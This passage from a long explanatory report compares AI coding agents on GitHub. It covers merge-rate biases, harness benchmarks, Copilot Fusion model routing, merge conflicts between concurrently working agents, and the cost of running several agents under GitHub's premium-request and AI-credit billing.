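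However, the adjustment depends on the assumption that projects where pull requests are easily merged are spread fairly evenly among the agents. The study's counts imply that at most 39 of the 309 repositories had work from more than one agent. Where a repository used a single agent, the data can't directly separate the agent's effect on the merge rate from the project's. Claude's 191 pull requests came from only 22 repositories, and if pull requests are unusually easy to merge in those, some of the project effect would be attributed to Claude.

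The model also does not control for the type of task, whereas Pinna and colleagues compared agents within each type but did not control for the repository. A study would need to control for both, and include far more of Claude's work, to rank Claude and Codex meaningfully.

### Why acceptance rate is a poor measure of skill

Copilot's last place seems more reliable, because it ranks last in every column of the table. But in 2025 the agents opened their pull requests at different stages of the work. Copilot opened a draft as soon as someone gave it a task, so its failures stayed public. Codex users saw the result in OpenAI's own program first and then decided whether to open a pull request. People using Claude Code on their own computers could also discard bad attempts privately.

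This can reverse a ranking. Suppose Copilot and Codex each get 100 tasks, and Copilot solves 65 while Codex solves 60. Copilot opens 100 draft pull requests, and its team merges the 65 that solve their tasks, for an acceptance rate of 65%. The Codex user notices 30 of the 40 failures and discards them. She opens the other 70 as pull requests, and her team merges 60, for a rate of 86%. Copilot solved more tasks, but its acceptance rate is 21 points lower.

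Larger counts have the same problem. In *aavetis/PRarena*, Willison (2025) searched GitHub in October 2025 and found that people had merged 84.2% of about 146,000 pull requests from Claude Code, 84.2% of 1.9 million from Codex and 61.5% of 247,000 from Copilot. He also described PR Arena, a site that calculates one success rate for all pull requests and another for only those marked as ready. The second rate is fairer to Copilot, because an abandoned draft is roughly like an attempt that a Codex user discards in private.

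The bias may be different in Agent HQ, where Claude and Codex open a pull request for each task but Copilot may leave its work on a branch without opening one. A future study of hosted agents could therefore make Copilot look better than it is, for the same reason that the 2025 data did so for Codex.

Agents also get different work. In the sample that Pinna and colleagues used, 41.6% of Copilot's pull requests were bug fixes, while 52.5% of Claude's were new features. Here is an invented example in which Agent B is better at both kinds of task but mostly gets the harder kind:

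| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation merged | 68 of 80 (85%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| New features merged | 10 of 20 (50%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Everything merged | 78 of 100 (78%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |

Agent A is 12 points ahead overall, even though Agent B does better at both jobs. This is known as Simpson's paradox. Comparing agents within each type of task removes the problem only if the tasks of that type are about equally hard. "Bug fix" covers both a postcode check that rejects a space and a payment system that fails once a week for no obvious reason. If developers save the second kind for the agent they trust most, that agent's rate will fall. Working mainly in strict projects also lowers an agent's rate, which matters a lot because Russo found that repositories vary widely.

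There is also very little data on Claude. Its 92.3% merge rate for documentation, the best of any agent in that study, comes from 12 merged pull requests out of 13. The 95% interval for that rate is about 67% to 99%. For all 139 of its pull requests, the interval is about 64% to 79%, which includes the rates of both Copilot and Codex.

A merge doesn't prove that the work was good. Rahman and colleagues used an automatic classifier to check whether each commit message explained both what had changed and why. Claude averaged 0.68, Copilot 0.41 and Codex 0.32, so Codex, which had the highest acceptance rate, explained its changes least often. These scores don't measure the quality of the code either, but explanations help a programmer who has to work out a year later why a change was made. The Python study is somewhat reassuring, because Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent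 pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones and found that the agents' were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely.

### Tests with identical tasks

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by giving the agents the same tasks and checking the results with hidden tests. The most direct comparison of Claude and Codex comes from Arjmandi's study. Before choosing the 80 tasks for his main test, he ran all 256 of his tasks once with Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's harness and once with GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's. Claude solved 54.3% and Codex solved 58.2%.

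Claude and Codex had the same result on 232 of the tasks. Going by the percentages, Codex alone solved 17 of the other 24, and Claude alone solved 7. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 6% of the time. This is modest evidence in favor of Codex, and both companies have since replaced the models tested. The overlap in results also suggests that much the same tasks are hard for both agents. A developer who ran both on every task and always recognized the right answer would have solved only seven more tasks than with Codex alone.

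GitHub's own test compared harnesses running the same model and found about equal completion rates. GitHub ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both Copilot's command-line program and Claude Code, and ran GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in Copilot's program and Codex CLI. The five task sets included two of bug fixes and other changes to real repositories, one of terminal work, and an internal one for Windows. For the main comparison, every agent had the same context size and a medium reasoning setting, with web tools and outside connections switched off.

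Whether Copilot did slightly better or worse than the other agents depended on the model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug fixes, it did better than Claude Code with both Claude models but worse than Codex CLI with both GPT models. On a set that tests how agents use "skills" (packaged instructions for particular jobs), the pattern reversed. GitHub said all the differences were within the normal variation between runs.

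GitHub designed, ran and published this test itself. On the smaller sets, it ran each agent five times and reported the best run instead of the average. This makes every agent look better than a user should expect, and it favors agents whose results vary more. The identical settings make the experiment cleaner, but they also remove some of the differences between the products in daily use.

Independent results are similar. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a single command tool. They also reran many of the combinations unchanged, which most earlier comparisons had not done. On 45 hard tasks, switching the harness changed the result of 13% of the tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the same harness.

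With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs, mini-SWE-agent solved 37 and OpenCode solved 38. On 391 other tasks, where small differences are easier to detect, Claude Code solved 95.1%, against 93.1% and 93.4% for the other two. So Claude Code may give Anthropic's own model a small advantage of about two percentage points. Averaged over four models on the larger set of tasks, Claude Code and the far simpler mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points.

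The exceptions involved cheaper models. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the others with one model and 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with another. Liu and Han didn't test Copilot or Codex as harnesses, so their results support GitHub's finding only indirectly.

Internet access can spoil this sort of test. In early runs, the agents looked up the official fix on GitHub in 71% of attempts with the DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut off the internet.

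If the harness makes so little difference to success, a developer deciding whether to assign an issue to Claude or Codex is mostly choosing between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's, and GitHub now offers to make that choice for her.

### Can Copilot choose for the developer?

GitHub (2026) released Copilot Fusion on October 28. It appears in Copilot's model menu, but it isn't a model. The developer picks an effort level (Standard, High or Max), and Fusion decides which models to use for each prompt and how to combine them. It has three ways of working:

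- **Single:** One model does the whole task.
- **Cascade:** An efficient model tries first. A judge model then accepts the result or passes the task to a stronger model, which starts again.
- **Critique:** One model writes a draft, another reviews it without being able to edit it, and the first revises it if necessary.

*Project HydraFusion*, GitHub's post about the preview version, describes the choice as an optimization problem. The software estimates how much reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use a task involves, then looks for the most efficient way to reach a required level of quality.

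The main outside test comes from *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems. It compared Fusion's Max setting with Claude Code running Opus 5.5 at its highest setting, and with Devin Fusion, a similar product from Cognition. The overall score is the average of three benchmarks. The costs are calculated from the model makers' API prices, so a Copilot subscriber may pay a different amount.

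| | Copilot Fusion Max | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 Max | Devin Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 60 | 62 | 62 |
| Cost per task | $5.59 | $11.42 | $8.00 |
| FrontierCode score | 51 | 56 | 54 |

Fusion cost about half as much as Claude Code and scored two points lower. It used 7.2 million tokens per task, about half as many as Claude Code, so the saving came at least partly from using fewer tokens and not just from using cheaper models.

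The overall gap is small, but the differences on individual benchmarks are larger. Fusion had the top score, 71, on Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a terminal, but it was five points behind Claude Code on FrontierCode. FrontierCode consists of software engineering tasks in repositories, so it is the closest of the three benchmarks to what agents do in Agent HQ. Cognition, which created FrontierCode, also makes Devin, one of the products on the list.

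Chance could account for some of these gaps. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, the current index has 322 tasks, with three attempts at each. Liu and Han calculated that a single comparison on 445 tasks would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. Three attempts per task help, but a two-point difference is still too small to rank one agent above another. The difference in cost is much larger and more convincing.

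GitHub's own claims need more care. Franzen (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance*, pointed out that the article from Artificial Analysis didn't include the figures behind GitHub's claim that Fusion took 40% less time. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has promoted savings of up to 77%, which is the largest reduction in a separate test that GitHub ran itself.

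In November, GitHub (2026) reported that Fusion Max had scored 71.2% on a public leaderboard for the next version of Terminal-Bench. It scored 5.4 points higher than Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 and cost 57% and 88% less, respectively. Artificial Analysis lists 66 tasks for that version, so the lead amounts to fewer than four tasks. Fusion had also already done best on this kind of test.

Automatic routing probably makes it less useful to choose an agent by hand for routine work in Copilot. Few developers know which of a dozen models is best for a given bug, and they couldn't learn it from the acceptance studies. People also forget to change the setting. In GitHub's announcement, an AT&T engineer said developers there would pick a powerful model for a difficult task and leave it on for everyday ones. GitHub chose that quote to promote the product, but the habit is plausible.

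Fusion's models all run in Copilot's harness, and nothing in GitHub's announcements suggests that it can pass an issue to the hosted Claude or Codex agent, so a developer who wants one of those still has to select it. The harness tests suggest that she would rarely solve many more bugs that way, but she may prefer how one agent writes code, as Gradle's reviewer did, or want to know exactly which model produced a change. Fusion also makes comparing agents harder, for the same reason the "Auto" setting does.

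Fusion's results will also depend on which models a company allows, because administrators can remove models from its pool. A company that allows only OpenAI's models would have a different product from the one Artificial Analysis tested. Mitchell (2026), in *GitHub launches HydraFusion preview for Copilot coding*, reported in September that the preview worked best on the first prompt of a coding task. GitHub has improved the system since then, but the published benchmarks don't show how well it handles long conversations, such as a fourth round of comments on the same pull request.

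Cascade is also risky because it depends on the judge detecting when the cheaper model has failed. If the judge accepts a tidy but harmful change, such as the postcode fix that altered stored addresses, the task is never passed to the stronger model. When a mistake like that would do serious harm, the developer can select a strong model herself.

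## Do agents working at the same time get in each other's way?

They can, if the developer wants to merge work from more than one of them. If Claude, Codex and Copilot all write a fix for the postcode bug, their drafts will probably clash because all three edit the same few lines. That does no harm, since she merges one draft and closes the other two. Clashes matter when she gives the agents different tasks, such as the postcode bug to Claude, a gift-card page to Codex and delivery labels to Copilot, and wants to merge all three results.

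In public repositories in 2025, two pull requests open at the same time conflicted about one time in five if they came from the same agent, and about two times in five if they came from different agents. The researchers who found that gap have since reexamined it and no longer treat it as evidence that mixing agents causes conflicts. None of this work covers Agent HQ.

### Three kinds of conflict

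Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, divide conflicts into textual, build and semantic ones. Suppose the shop checks postcodes with this function, written in TypeScript:

```ts
function isValid(postcode: string): boolean {
  return PATTERN.test(postcode);
}
```

A textual conflict occurs when Git can't combine two changes. For example, Claude might edit the second line so that the check ignores spaces, while Codex, working on another issue, edits the same line so that the check accepts lowercase letters. Git can't determine what the line should now be, so it stops the second merge and marks the place for someone to resolve.

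In a build conflict, Git combines the changes but the resulting program won't compile. Say Claude adds a second input, `country`, to the `isValid` function and updates every existing call. Meanwhile, Codex writes the gift-card page in a new file that still calls `isValid(postcode)`. The agents edited different files, so Git merges both changes without a warning, but the build fails because Codex's call lacks a country.

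In a semantic conflict, the merged program builds but does the wrong thing. Suppose the shop currently rejects postcodes with spaces, so it saves each postcode with only one spelling. Codex relies on that when it writes code to group parcels by postcode. Claude then makes the shop accept "SW1A 1AA" as well as "SW1A1AA". Each change passes its own tests, but once the developer merges both, parcels for two neighbors who type the same postcode differently end up in different delivery rounds.

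Git detects only textual conflicts. A compiler finds build conflicts, but finding semantic conflicts takes a test that exercises both changes together or a reader who happens to notice the problem. The large studies count textual conflicts because researchers can find thousands of them without installing and running each project.

### How often do agents' pull requests overlap?

Xu and colleagues looked for agent pull requests that were open at the same time in the same repository, using the most detailed part of AIDev, which has 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories. They found overlaps in 1,129 repositories (40.2%), and 79.4% of the pull requests overlapped with at least one other. When they extended each pull request's open period by a week in both directions, the shares rose to 53.4% of repositories and 95.0% of pull requests.

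Nearly all the overlapping pairs came from one agent. Of 580,913 pairs, only 2,896 (0.5%) were cross-agent pairs, meaning that different agents wrote the two pull requests. That percentage makes mixing look rarer than it was, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of pull requests:

pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Ten pull requests open at once make 45 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500, so a few busy repositories can dominate a count of pairs. Ten repositories supplied 91.4% of all the pairs in the study, so the 0.5% mostly describes those ten. Counting repositories gives a better idea of how many teams mixed agents. Cross-agent pairs occurred in 122 repositories, or 4.3% of all repositories in the study and 10.8% of those with any overlap.

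Very few of the cross-agent pairs involved Claude, and 78% paired Codex with Cursor, Devin or Copilot. Claude Code opened few pull requests, and 39.7% of them overlapped with another pull request from an agent, compared with 80.9% for Codex. The data therefore contain very few cases of the setup Agent HQ offers, with Claude, Codex and Copilot all working in one repository.

### How much of GitHub's work do agents start now?

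AIDev's detailed data stops in July 2025, and agents have become far more active since then. The usual figure comes from GitHub's yearly activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), released on October 28. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. That was 110 million pull requests in one month, about six times as many as in March. GitHub's activity totals generally include private repositories, which AIDev leaves out.

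GitHub counts a pull request if an agent it can detect wrote the first draft (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). It doesn't count lines of code, so the figure doesn't mean that agents write 40% of the software. A person may also have rewritten most of the draft before the merge. GitHub calls the figure a floor because it misses agents that leave no trace.

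Other definitions give much lower numbers. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) counted contributions co-authored by an agent in a million open-source repositories and found that their share rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026.

The mix of agents has changed too. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests that Xu and colleagues studied. In Amplifying's counts from May 2026 onward, Claude Code opened about 90,500 pull requests on an average weekday, Codex an estimated 28,200, and Copilot's agent about 2,700. Overlap is therefore probably more common than in 2025, and Claude is probably involved in much more of it. However, GitHub's 40% doesn't show how many repositories use more than one agent.

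### How often do overlapping pull requests conflict?

Xu and colleagues tested this by replaying real merges. They took one same-agent pair of branches from each of 625 repositories and one cross-agent pair from each of the 122 that had any, so that a few busy projects wouldn't dominate the result. They downloaded both branches in each pair and had Git try to combine them. They couldn't do this for 31 pairs, mostly because someone had deleted a branch.

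| | Pairs tested | Pairs in conflict | Conflict rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent | 601 | 119 | 19.8% | 16.8% to 23.2% |
| Different agents | 115 | 48 | 41.7% | 33.1% to 50.9% |

In about 58% of the conflicts, the two pull requests made different edits to the same part of a file, as in the postcode function. In another 27%, one pull request deleted a file that the other had edited. In 15%, both pull requests created a file with the same name but different contents. For example, two agents that each need a postcode helper and can't see each other's work may both create `postcode-utils.ts`.

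Source code made up 84.4% of the conflicted files. Lists of the outside libraries a project needs, which programmers often blame for conflicts, made up only 3.9%, though they appeared in 19.2% of the conflicting pairs. Pairs with many conflicted files count for more in the file percentages, and the 167 conflicting pairs averaged about ten such files each.

### Does mixing agents cause the conflicts?

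The two intervals in the table don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the same-agent and cross-agent pairs mostly came from different repositories. Projects that use several agents may be busier or less tidy than those that use one, and their pull requests may be larger.

In October, the same three researchers checked this in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) by comparing the two kinds of pair within the 60 repositories that had a testable example of each. The cross-agent pair conflicted in 26 repositories (43.3%) and the same-agent pair in 17 (28.3%), a gap of 15 percentage points, down from 22. The outcomes differed in 21 repositories. Only the cross-agent pair conflicted in 15 of these, and only the same-agent pair in the other 6. If the two kinds were equally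 prone to conflict, a split at least that uneven would happen 7.8% of the time, so the evidence for a gap became fairly weak.

Subramanian and colleagues also looked at which agents were in the cross-agent pairs, because some agents' pull requests conflict more often than others', even with pull requests by the same agent. From those same-agent rates, they would have expected 37.4% of the cross-agent pairs to conflict. The actual rate was 41.7%, so mixing agents could explain only about four percentage points. They decided not to claim that combining different companies' agents makes conflicts more likely.

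In a larger sample from the same study, however, cross-agent pairs conflicted more often than same-agent pairs (31.8% against 20.9%). The sample contained 5,936 pairs of merged pull requests that had edited some of the same source files. But the comparison didn't match pairs by repository or size, and the conflict rate rose from 10.3% for pairs with up to 1,000 changed lines to 34.3% for those with more than 20,000.

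Another problem with the raw rates is that in 79 of the 167 conflicts (47.3%), the two pull requests had no edited file in common. This can happen when one branch is older than the other. Suppose Claude starts a branch on Monday and edits the checkout file. On Wednesday, the team merges a colleague's change to the same file. Codex starts its branch on Thursday, so it has the colleague's version, but it edits only the delivery labels. If someone tries to combine the two agents' branches, Git compares both with Monday's code and reports a conflict in the checkout file, although the conflict is really between Claude's change and the colleague's.

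Subramanian and colleagues tested this explanation by applying each pair's own edits to a common starting point. They could do this for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 then merged cleanly. In July, Xu and colleagues had called their conflict rates a conservative lower bound because the rates leave out build and semantic conflicts. The rates do miss those kinds, but at least 48 of the textual conflicts they include came from out-of-date branches, not from conflicts between the two agents' edits. If teams tend to use different agents at different times, cross-agent pairs might also start from versions that are further apart, which would widen the gap, but nobody has tested this.

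I don't think a 41.7% rate is enough reason for a team to use only one agent to avoid conflicts. The size of the changes and the age of the branches are better things to worry about.

### Conflicts with the main branch

A developer who merges one pull request at a time mostly needs to know whether the next one will still merge cleanly into the main branch. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) measured this in *AGENTICFLICT*, a dataset built from AIDev. They simulated merging 107,026 agent pull requests into their target branches, and 27.67% conflicted. The typical conflict involved two files, but a few very large ones raised the average to 540 conflicting lines.

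| Agent | Pull requests tested | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 16,954 | 15.2% |
| Cursor | 7,196 | 19.8% |
| Devin | 8,241 | 22.9% |
| Claude Code | 779 | 25.9% |
| Codex | 73,856 | 31.9% |

These rates apply only to unmerged pull requests. Ogenrwot and Businge left out merged ones because Git doesn't preserve conflicts that people resolved before merging. Since a conflict blocks a merge, conflicts are bound to be more common among unmerged pull requests. The 29,609 conflicting pull requests are only 3.2% of all 932,791 in AIDev, but the true share that had a conflict at some point must be higher.

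Some of the conflicts also probably come from neglected pull requests. For pull requests that were still open, the simulation used the latest version of the main branch, so one that its owner had forgotten for six months could conflict with any change made to main in that time. Ogenrwot and Businge cite an earlier study in which conflicts explained only a little over 1% of rejections.

This makes the differences between agents hard to interpret. Codex's rate is twice Copilot's, but teams merge most of Codex's pull requests quickly, so the ones left over aren't typical. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the pull requests' age, size or repository. Claude's figure is less precise than the others, with a 95% interval of about 23% to 29%. Without human pull requests from the same projects, we can't tell whether agents cause more conflicts than people do.

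### What reduces collisions?

**Separate copies.** Hosted agents already work on separate machines and branches, and VS Code users can give each local agent its own worktree. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested how much this helps. In their system, a manager agent divides a large job among several "engineer" agents that all run the same model. They compared engineers in separate worktrees with engineers who shared one folder and had instructions not to interfere with one another. These are the scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

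| | Writing Python libraries | Reproducing research papers |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.1 | 57.2 |
| Several agents, shared folder | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| Several agents, separate worktrees | 59.1 | 63.3 |

In the research papers, several agents sharing one folder did worse than a single agent, so telling agents not to interfere with each other isn't enough. Worktrees stop one agent from overwriting another's unfinished files, but they only postpone a disagreement about the postcode function until someone merges the work.

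Adding agents also stops helping fairly soon. On the library tasks, four engineer agents did better than two, but eight did worse than four. Four were also slower than a single agent, taking about 26 minutes on average against 12, partly because the system still had to merge and test their work one piece at a time.

**Smaller tasks.** In AgenticFlict, about 10% of pull requests conflicted in the group with a median of 2 changed lines, and nearly 30% in the group with a median of 25. Among larger pull requests, the rate levelled off at 32% to 33%, then fell slightly for the largest. Splitting a 500-line task into 100-line tasks may therefore not reduce each pull request's chance of a conflict by much, and it leaves more of them to merge. Choosing tasks in different parts of the code probably helps more. Among 577,045 pairs that overlapped in time, Subramanian and colleagues found that only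 7.4% had edited any of the same files.

Agents that edit different files may still do the same work, however. Of 6,945 pairs with nearly identical titles, 79.6% had no edited file in common. Some of these may have been two solutions to one problem, and a team could often have merged both without a Git conflict.

**Ordering.** Geng and Neubig's manager agent starts a task only after the system has merged everything the task depends on. In the shop, the developer would merge Claude's new `country` input before assigning the gift-card page to Codex, which would then write the call correctly. This prevents the build conflict if she knows about the dependency in advance.

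Preventing agents from editing the same files at the same time also slows the work. Subramanian and colleagues simulated different schedules using the history of 97 repositories. Handling one pull request at a time eliminated all overlapping edits, but the work took a median of 167% longer from start to finish. Delaying only the pull requests that a model predicted would overlap removed 92% of the overlaps and took 65% longer. Even with perfect predictions, the work took 33% longer. The simulation counts shared files, not actual conflicts, and assumes that agents would have done the same work after a delay.

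**Checking the combined code.** Git can try out a merge without changing any files, and in the same study this took a median of 0.02 seconds. A team can check every pair of open pull requests this way instead of guessing which will conflict, but the check finds only textual conflicts. To look for other conflicts, the developer should merge Claude's change, update Codex's branch with the new main version, and rerun the full tests, because Codex's earlier tests ran on code without Claude's change.

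Even then, the tests will catch the parcel problem only if one of them uses two spellings of the same postcode. Closer review can help. On eight of the library tasks, Geng and Neubig's system passed 60.2% of tests when the manager reviewed every round of work and 55.1% when the engineers checked their own. However, the extra review made the runs 64% longer.

**Letting agents resolve conflicts.** In Geng and Neubig's system, the agent whose change conflicts has to fetch the latest version, combine the two and submit again. How hard this is depends on the conflict. Subramanian and colleagues studied how projects resolved 1,469 conflicting passages. In about half, the final code exactly matched the later pull request, and in 28% it matched the earlier one. In the other 24%, the final code matched neither version, nor the two placed one after the other.

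The postcode function belongs in that last group. If an agent keeps Codex's line, customers can't type a space, and if it keeps Claude's, they can't use lowercase. The developer needs a new line that does both:

```ts
return PATTERN.test(postcode.replace(" ", "").toUpperCase());
```

An agent can easily combine two changes if it knows what each was for. After merging Claude's fix, a developer can give @codex a link to Claude's pull request and ask it to update its own branch, keep both behaviors, and run both sets of tests.

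## What does running several agents cost?

In February, giving the postcode bug to all three agents and asking for one correction took four premium requests, which cost 16 cents for a developer who had used up her monthly allowance. Since June, when GitHub began charging by the amount of text the models process, the same work has cost roughly $2.40 with mid-priced models, much less than the cost of her time reading three drafts.

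### The February terms

Under GitHub's launch terms, each session used one premium request from the developer's Copilot allowance, and developers didn't need a separate subscription to Anthropic or OpenAI. Copilot Pro included 300 requests a month for $10, and Pro+ included 1,500 for $39. Extra requests cost $0.04 each, according to GitHub's documentation of the old system.

This charge did not depend on the length of a session, so a one-line fix cost as much as a rewrite of forty files. GitHub (2025) had introduced the flat rate for Copilot's own agent the previous July, and counted a session whenever someone asked for a new pull request or changes to an existing one.

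Follow-up comments cost extra if they set an agent to work. Ten @claude comments could use ten premium requests, while one comment listing ten corrections used one. GitHub also charged a request for each message that redirected a Copilot session in progress. According to its documentation, GitHub multiplies each request by the chosen model's rate, which could be 5 or 20 for advanced reasoning models.

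As before, sessions also use GitHub Actions minutes, the running time of the agents' temporary computers. Each account gets some free minutes each month, which agents share with the project's ordinary tests. Three 15-minute sessions use 45 minutes, even if the developer discards two of the drafts.

### The switch to AI credits

On June 1, 2026, GitHub replaced premium requests with AI credits on monthly individual plans and on the Business and Enterprise plans. Individuals who had already paid for a year of Pro or Pro+ kept premium requests until their plan ran out, but GitHub raised their model multipliers that same day (GitHub, 2026).

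One credit is worth one cent. The charge for a session depends on the model and on how many tokens it processes, and GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists a price per million tokens for each kind:

- **Input** is text the model reads for the first time, such as the issue or a file of code.
- **Cached input** is text the model has already processed and reads again. Most of the tokens in a long session are of this kind, because the harness resends the conversation at every step. They usually cost a tenth of the input price or less.
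- **Cache write** is a charge for storing text so that it can be reused cheaply. Anthropic's models and OpenAI's newer ones have it.
- **Output** is what the model writes, and it costs the most. For Claude Sonnet 5, the price is $10 per million tokens, against $2 for input.

Every paid plan includes some credits:

| Plan | Price per month | Credits per month | Value of the credits |
|---|---|---|---|
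| Copilot Pro | $10 | 1,500 | $15 |
| Copilot Pro+ | $39 | 7,000 | $70 |
| Copilot Max | $100 | 20,000 | $200 |
| Copilot Business | $19 per user | 1,900 per user | $19 |
| Copilot Enterprise | $39 per user | 3,900 per user | $39 |

Individuals get more credits than they pay for because GitHub adds a "flex allotment", which it can change as model prices change. Unused credits expire at the end of the month, according to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*. Companies pool their users' credits, so a developer who runs three agents on every task can use up her colleagues' share. Over the summer, existing Business and Enterprise customers had a larger allowance worth $30 and $70 per user, respectively. When this ended in September, their included credits fell by 37% and 44%.

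Under the old system, a developer who ran out of premium requests could continue with a cheaper model, but that is no longer possible. If a company allows paid usage, it pays one cent for each credit beyond the pool. GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing* warns that budgets for a whole company or department don't stop spending at the limit by default, so charges can continue until an administrator turns on the option to stop them. Budgets for individual users always stop spending at the limit.

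### GitHub's reason and the complaints

GitHub said a quick question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost the customer the same amount. It had absorbed much of the difference and called the old pricing model "no longer sustainable." This is believable, since a flat price per session encourages customers to hand over their longest tasks, and Agent HQ made it easy to give each task to three agents.

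Many customers were angry anyway. On the day of the change, Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* collected reports from people who had used a month's credits in less than a day. One had spent 171 credits on one complex prompt, and another had spent 5,000 on a couple of commits. Some had run their earlier usage through GitHub's estimator and found that the same usage would now cost thousands of dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Github Copilot customers report up to 100-fold price hikes* described similar reactions.

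A bill rises a hundredfold when a session costs $4 instead of $0.04. In Gradle's trial, Claude Fable 5.1 used $4.34 to fix one small documentation bug. But people who post their bills online are not typical customers. Someone who mostly asks short questions may now pay less, because a quick question to a cheap model can cost under one credit, while an extra premium request used to cost the equivalent of four.

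GitHub wrote in its FAQ that "users with intense agentic usage will likely see an increase in costs," according to CloudZero. After customers questioned whether the first announced allowances were large enough, GitHub added the flex allotments and the Max plan before the switch took effect.

### The postcode bug under both systems

Suppose the developer assigns the issue to Claude, Codex and Copilot, chooses Codex's draft, and asks @codex for one round of corrections. Under the February terms, this would have used four premium requests, one for each agent's first session and one for the corrections. A Pro subscriber could do this 75 times a month before paying extra.

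To work out the cost in credits, assume that each agent reads 100,000 tokens of new text, rereads 1.4 million cached tokens and writes 20,000. This is about the size of Claude's session in Gradle's trial, which used 1.54 million tokens. Assume also that the correction takes half as many tokens of each kind, and that new text costs the cache-write price where a model has one. For Codex's first draft with GPT-5.3-Codex, the calculation is:

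0.1 × $1.75 + 1.4 × $0.175 + 0.02 × $14 = $0.70

Here are all four sessions at the prices GitHub listed in late November:

| Session | Model | New text | Cached text | Output | Total credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 28 | 20 | 73 |
| Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | 17.5 | 24.5 | 28 | 70 |
| Copilot | GPT-6.1 Sol | 25 | 14 | 20 | 59 |
| Codex's correction | GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.75 | 12.25 | 14 | 35 |
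| **All four** | | | | | **237** |

The total is $2.37, about 15 times the old price of four extra premium requests. Codex alone, with the same correction, would cost $1.05. A Pro subscriber's credits now cover six of these three-agent comparisons a month, down from 75, and a Business user's share of the pool covers eight.

The token counts are the least reliable part of this estimate. Ars Technica spent 94 credits building a simple Minesweeper game with Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly cheap model, so 60 or 70 credits for a small bug fix is plausible but could be low. Hard tasks cost much more. Even the economical Copilot Fusion averaged $5.59 per task in Artificial Analysis's test.

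### How much the model matters

The same token counts give very different totals with other models:

| Session | Cheaper models | Models above | More expensive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 5: $0.73 | Claude Sonnet 5: $0.73 | Claude Opus 5: $1.83 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 nano: $0.07 | GPT-5.3-Codex: $0.70 | GPT-5.3-Codex: $0.70 |
| Copilot | GPT-6 Luna: $0.04 | GPT-6.1 Sol: $0.59 | GPT-6 Astra: $3.65 |
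| Codex's correction | $0.04 | $0.35 | $0.35 |
| **Total** | **$0.88** | **$2.37** | **$6.53** |

Most of the increase in the last column comes from choosing GPT-6 Astra for Copilot. The hosted Claude and Codex agents offer fewer models than Copilot, and their selection changes often, so some of these combinations may not be available.

In practice, the token counts would change too. A cheap model may need several rounds of corrections, and each one is another session. A model can also use more tokens and still cost less. In Gradle's trial, GPT-6 Astra used 56% more tokens than Claude Fable 5.1 but cost 18% less. Astra's listed prices are the same as Fable's for new text and output and higher for cached text, so presumably more of its tokens were cached. The token count GitHub displays for a session is therefore a poor guide to its price unless the developer knows how many of the tokens were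 cached.

The "Auto" setting isn't a reliable way to save money either. GitHub gives paid subscribers a 10% discount on model costs when they use Auto in Copilot's own tools, including the cloud agent, but doesn't list Claude or Codex sessions among those tools. Some users in Ars Technica's report said Auto had picked expensive models for very simple questions.

### Reviews and reading time

An automatic Copilot review can cost more than writing the code it checks. GitHub estimates that a review costs an average of $0.25 at the "Lite" effort level, $1.50 at "Balanced" and $10 at "Max", plus Actions minutes. The default changed from Lite to Balanced on September 28. If a repository automatically requests a review of every pull request, reviewing the three postcode drafts now adds about $4.50 to the $2.37 for writing and correcting them. A team that often compares agents could set the default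 back to Lite, or turn off automatic reviews and request one only for the draft it wants to merge.

The developer's time is the largest cost. If she needs 10 minutes to read and test each draft, and her time costs the company $75 an hour, checking three drafts costs $37.50, compared with $12.50 for one. The Claude and Copilot sessions added $1.32 to the bill, but checking their drafts added $25. If she worked twice as fast, checking those two drafts would still cost about nine times as much as the sessions.

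The two extra drafts need to save her about 21 minutes to pay for themselves. They could easily do that if a single draft from Codex would have broken the delivery labels and lost her an afternoon. They are a waste of money for a routine fix that Codex would probably have got right.

She could instead try one agent at a time, and assign the issue to another only if the draft is wrong. If each agent independently succeeds 60% of the time, she needs a second draft in 40% of cases and a third in 16%:

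1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56 drafts on average

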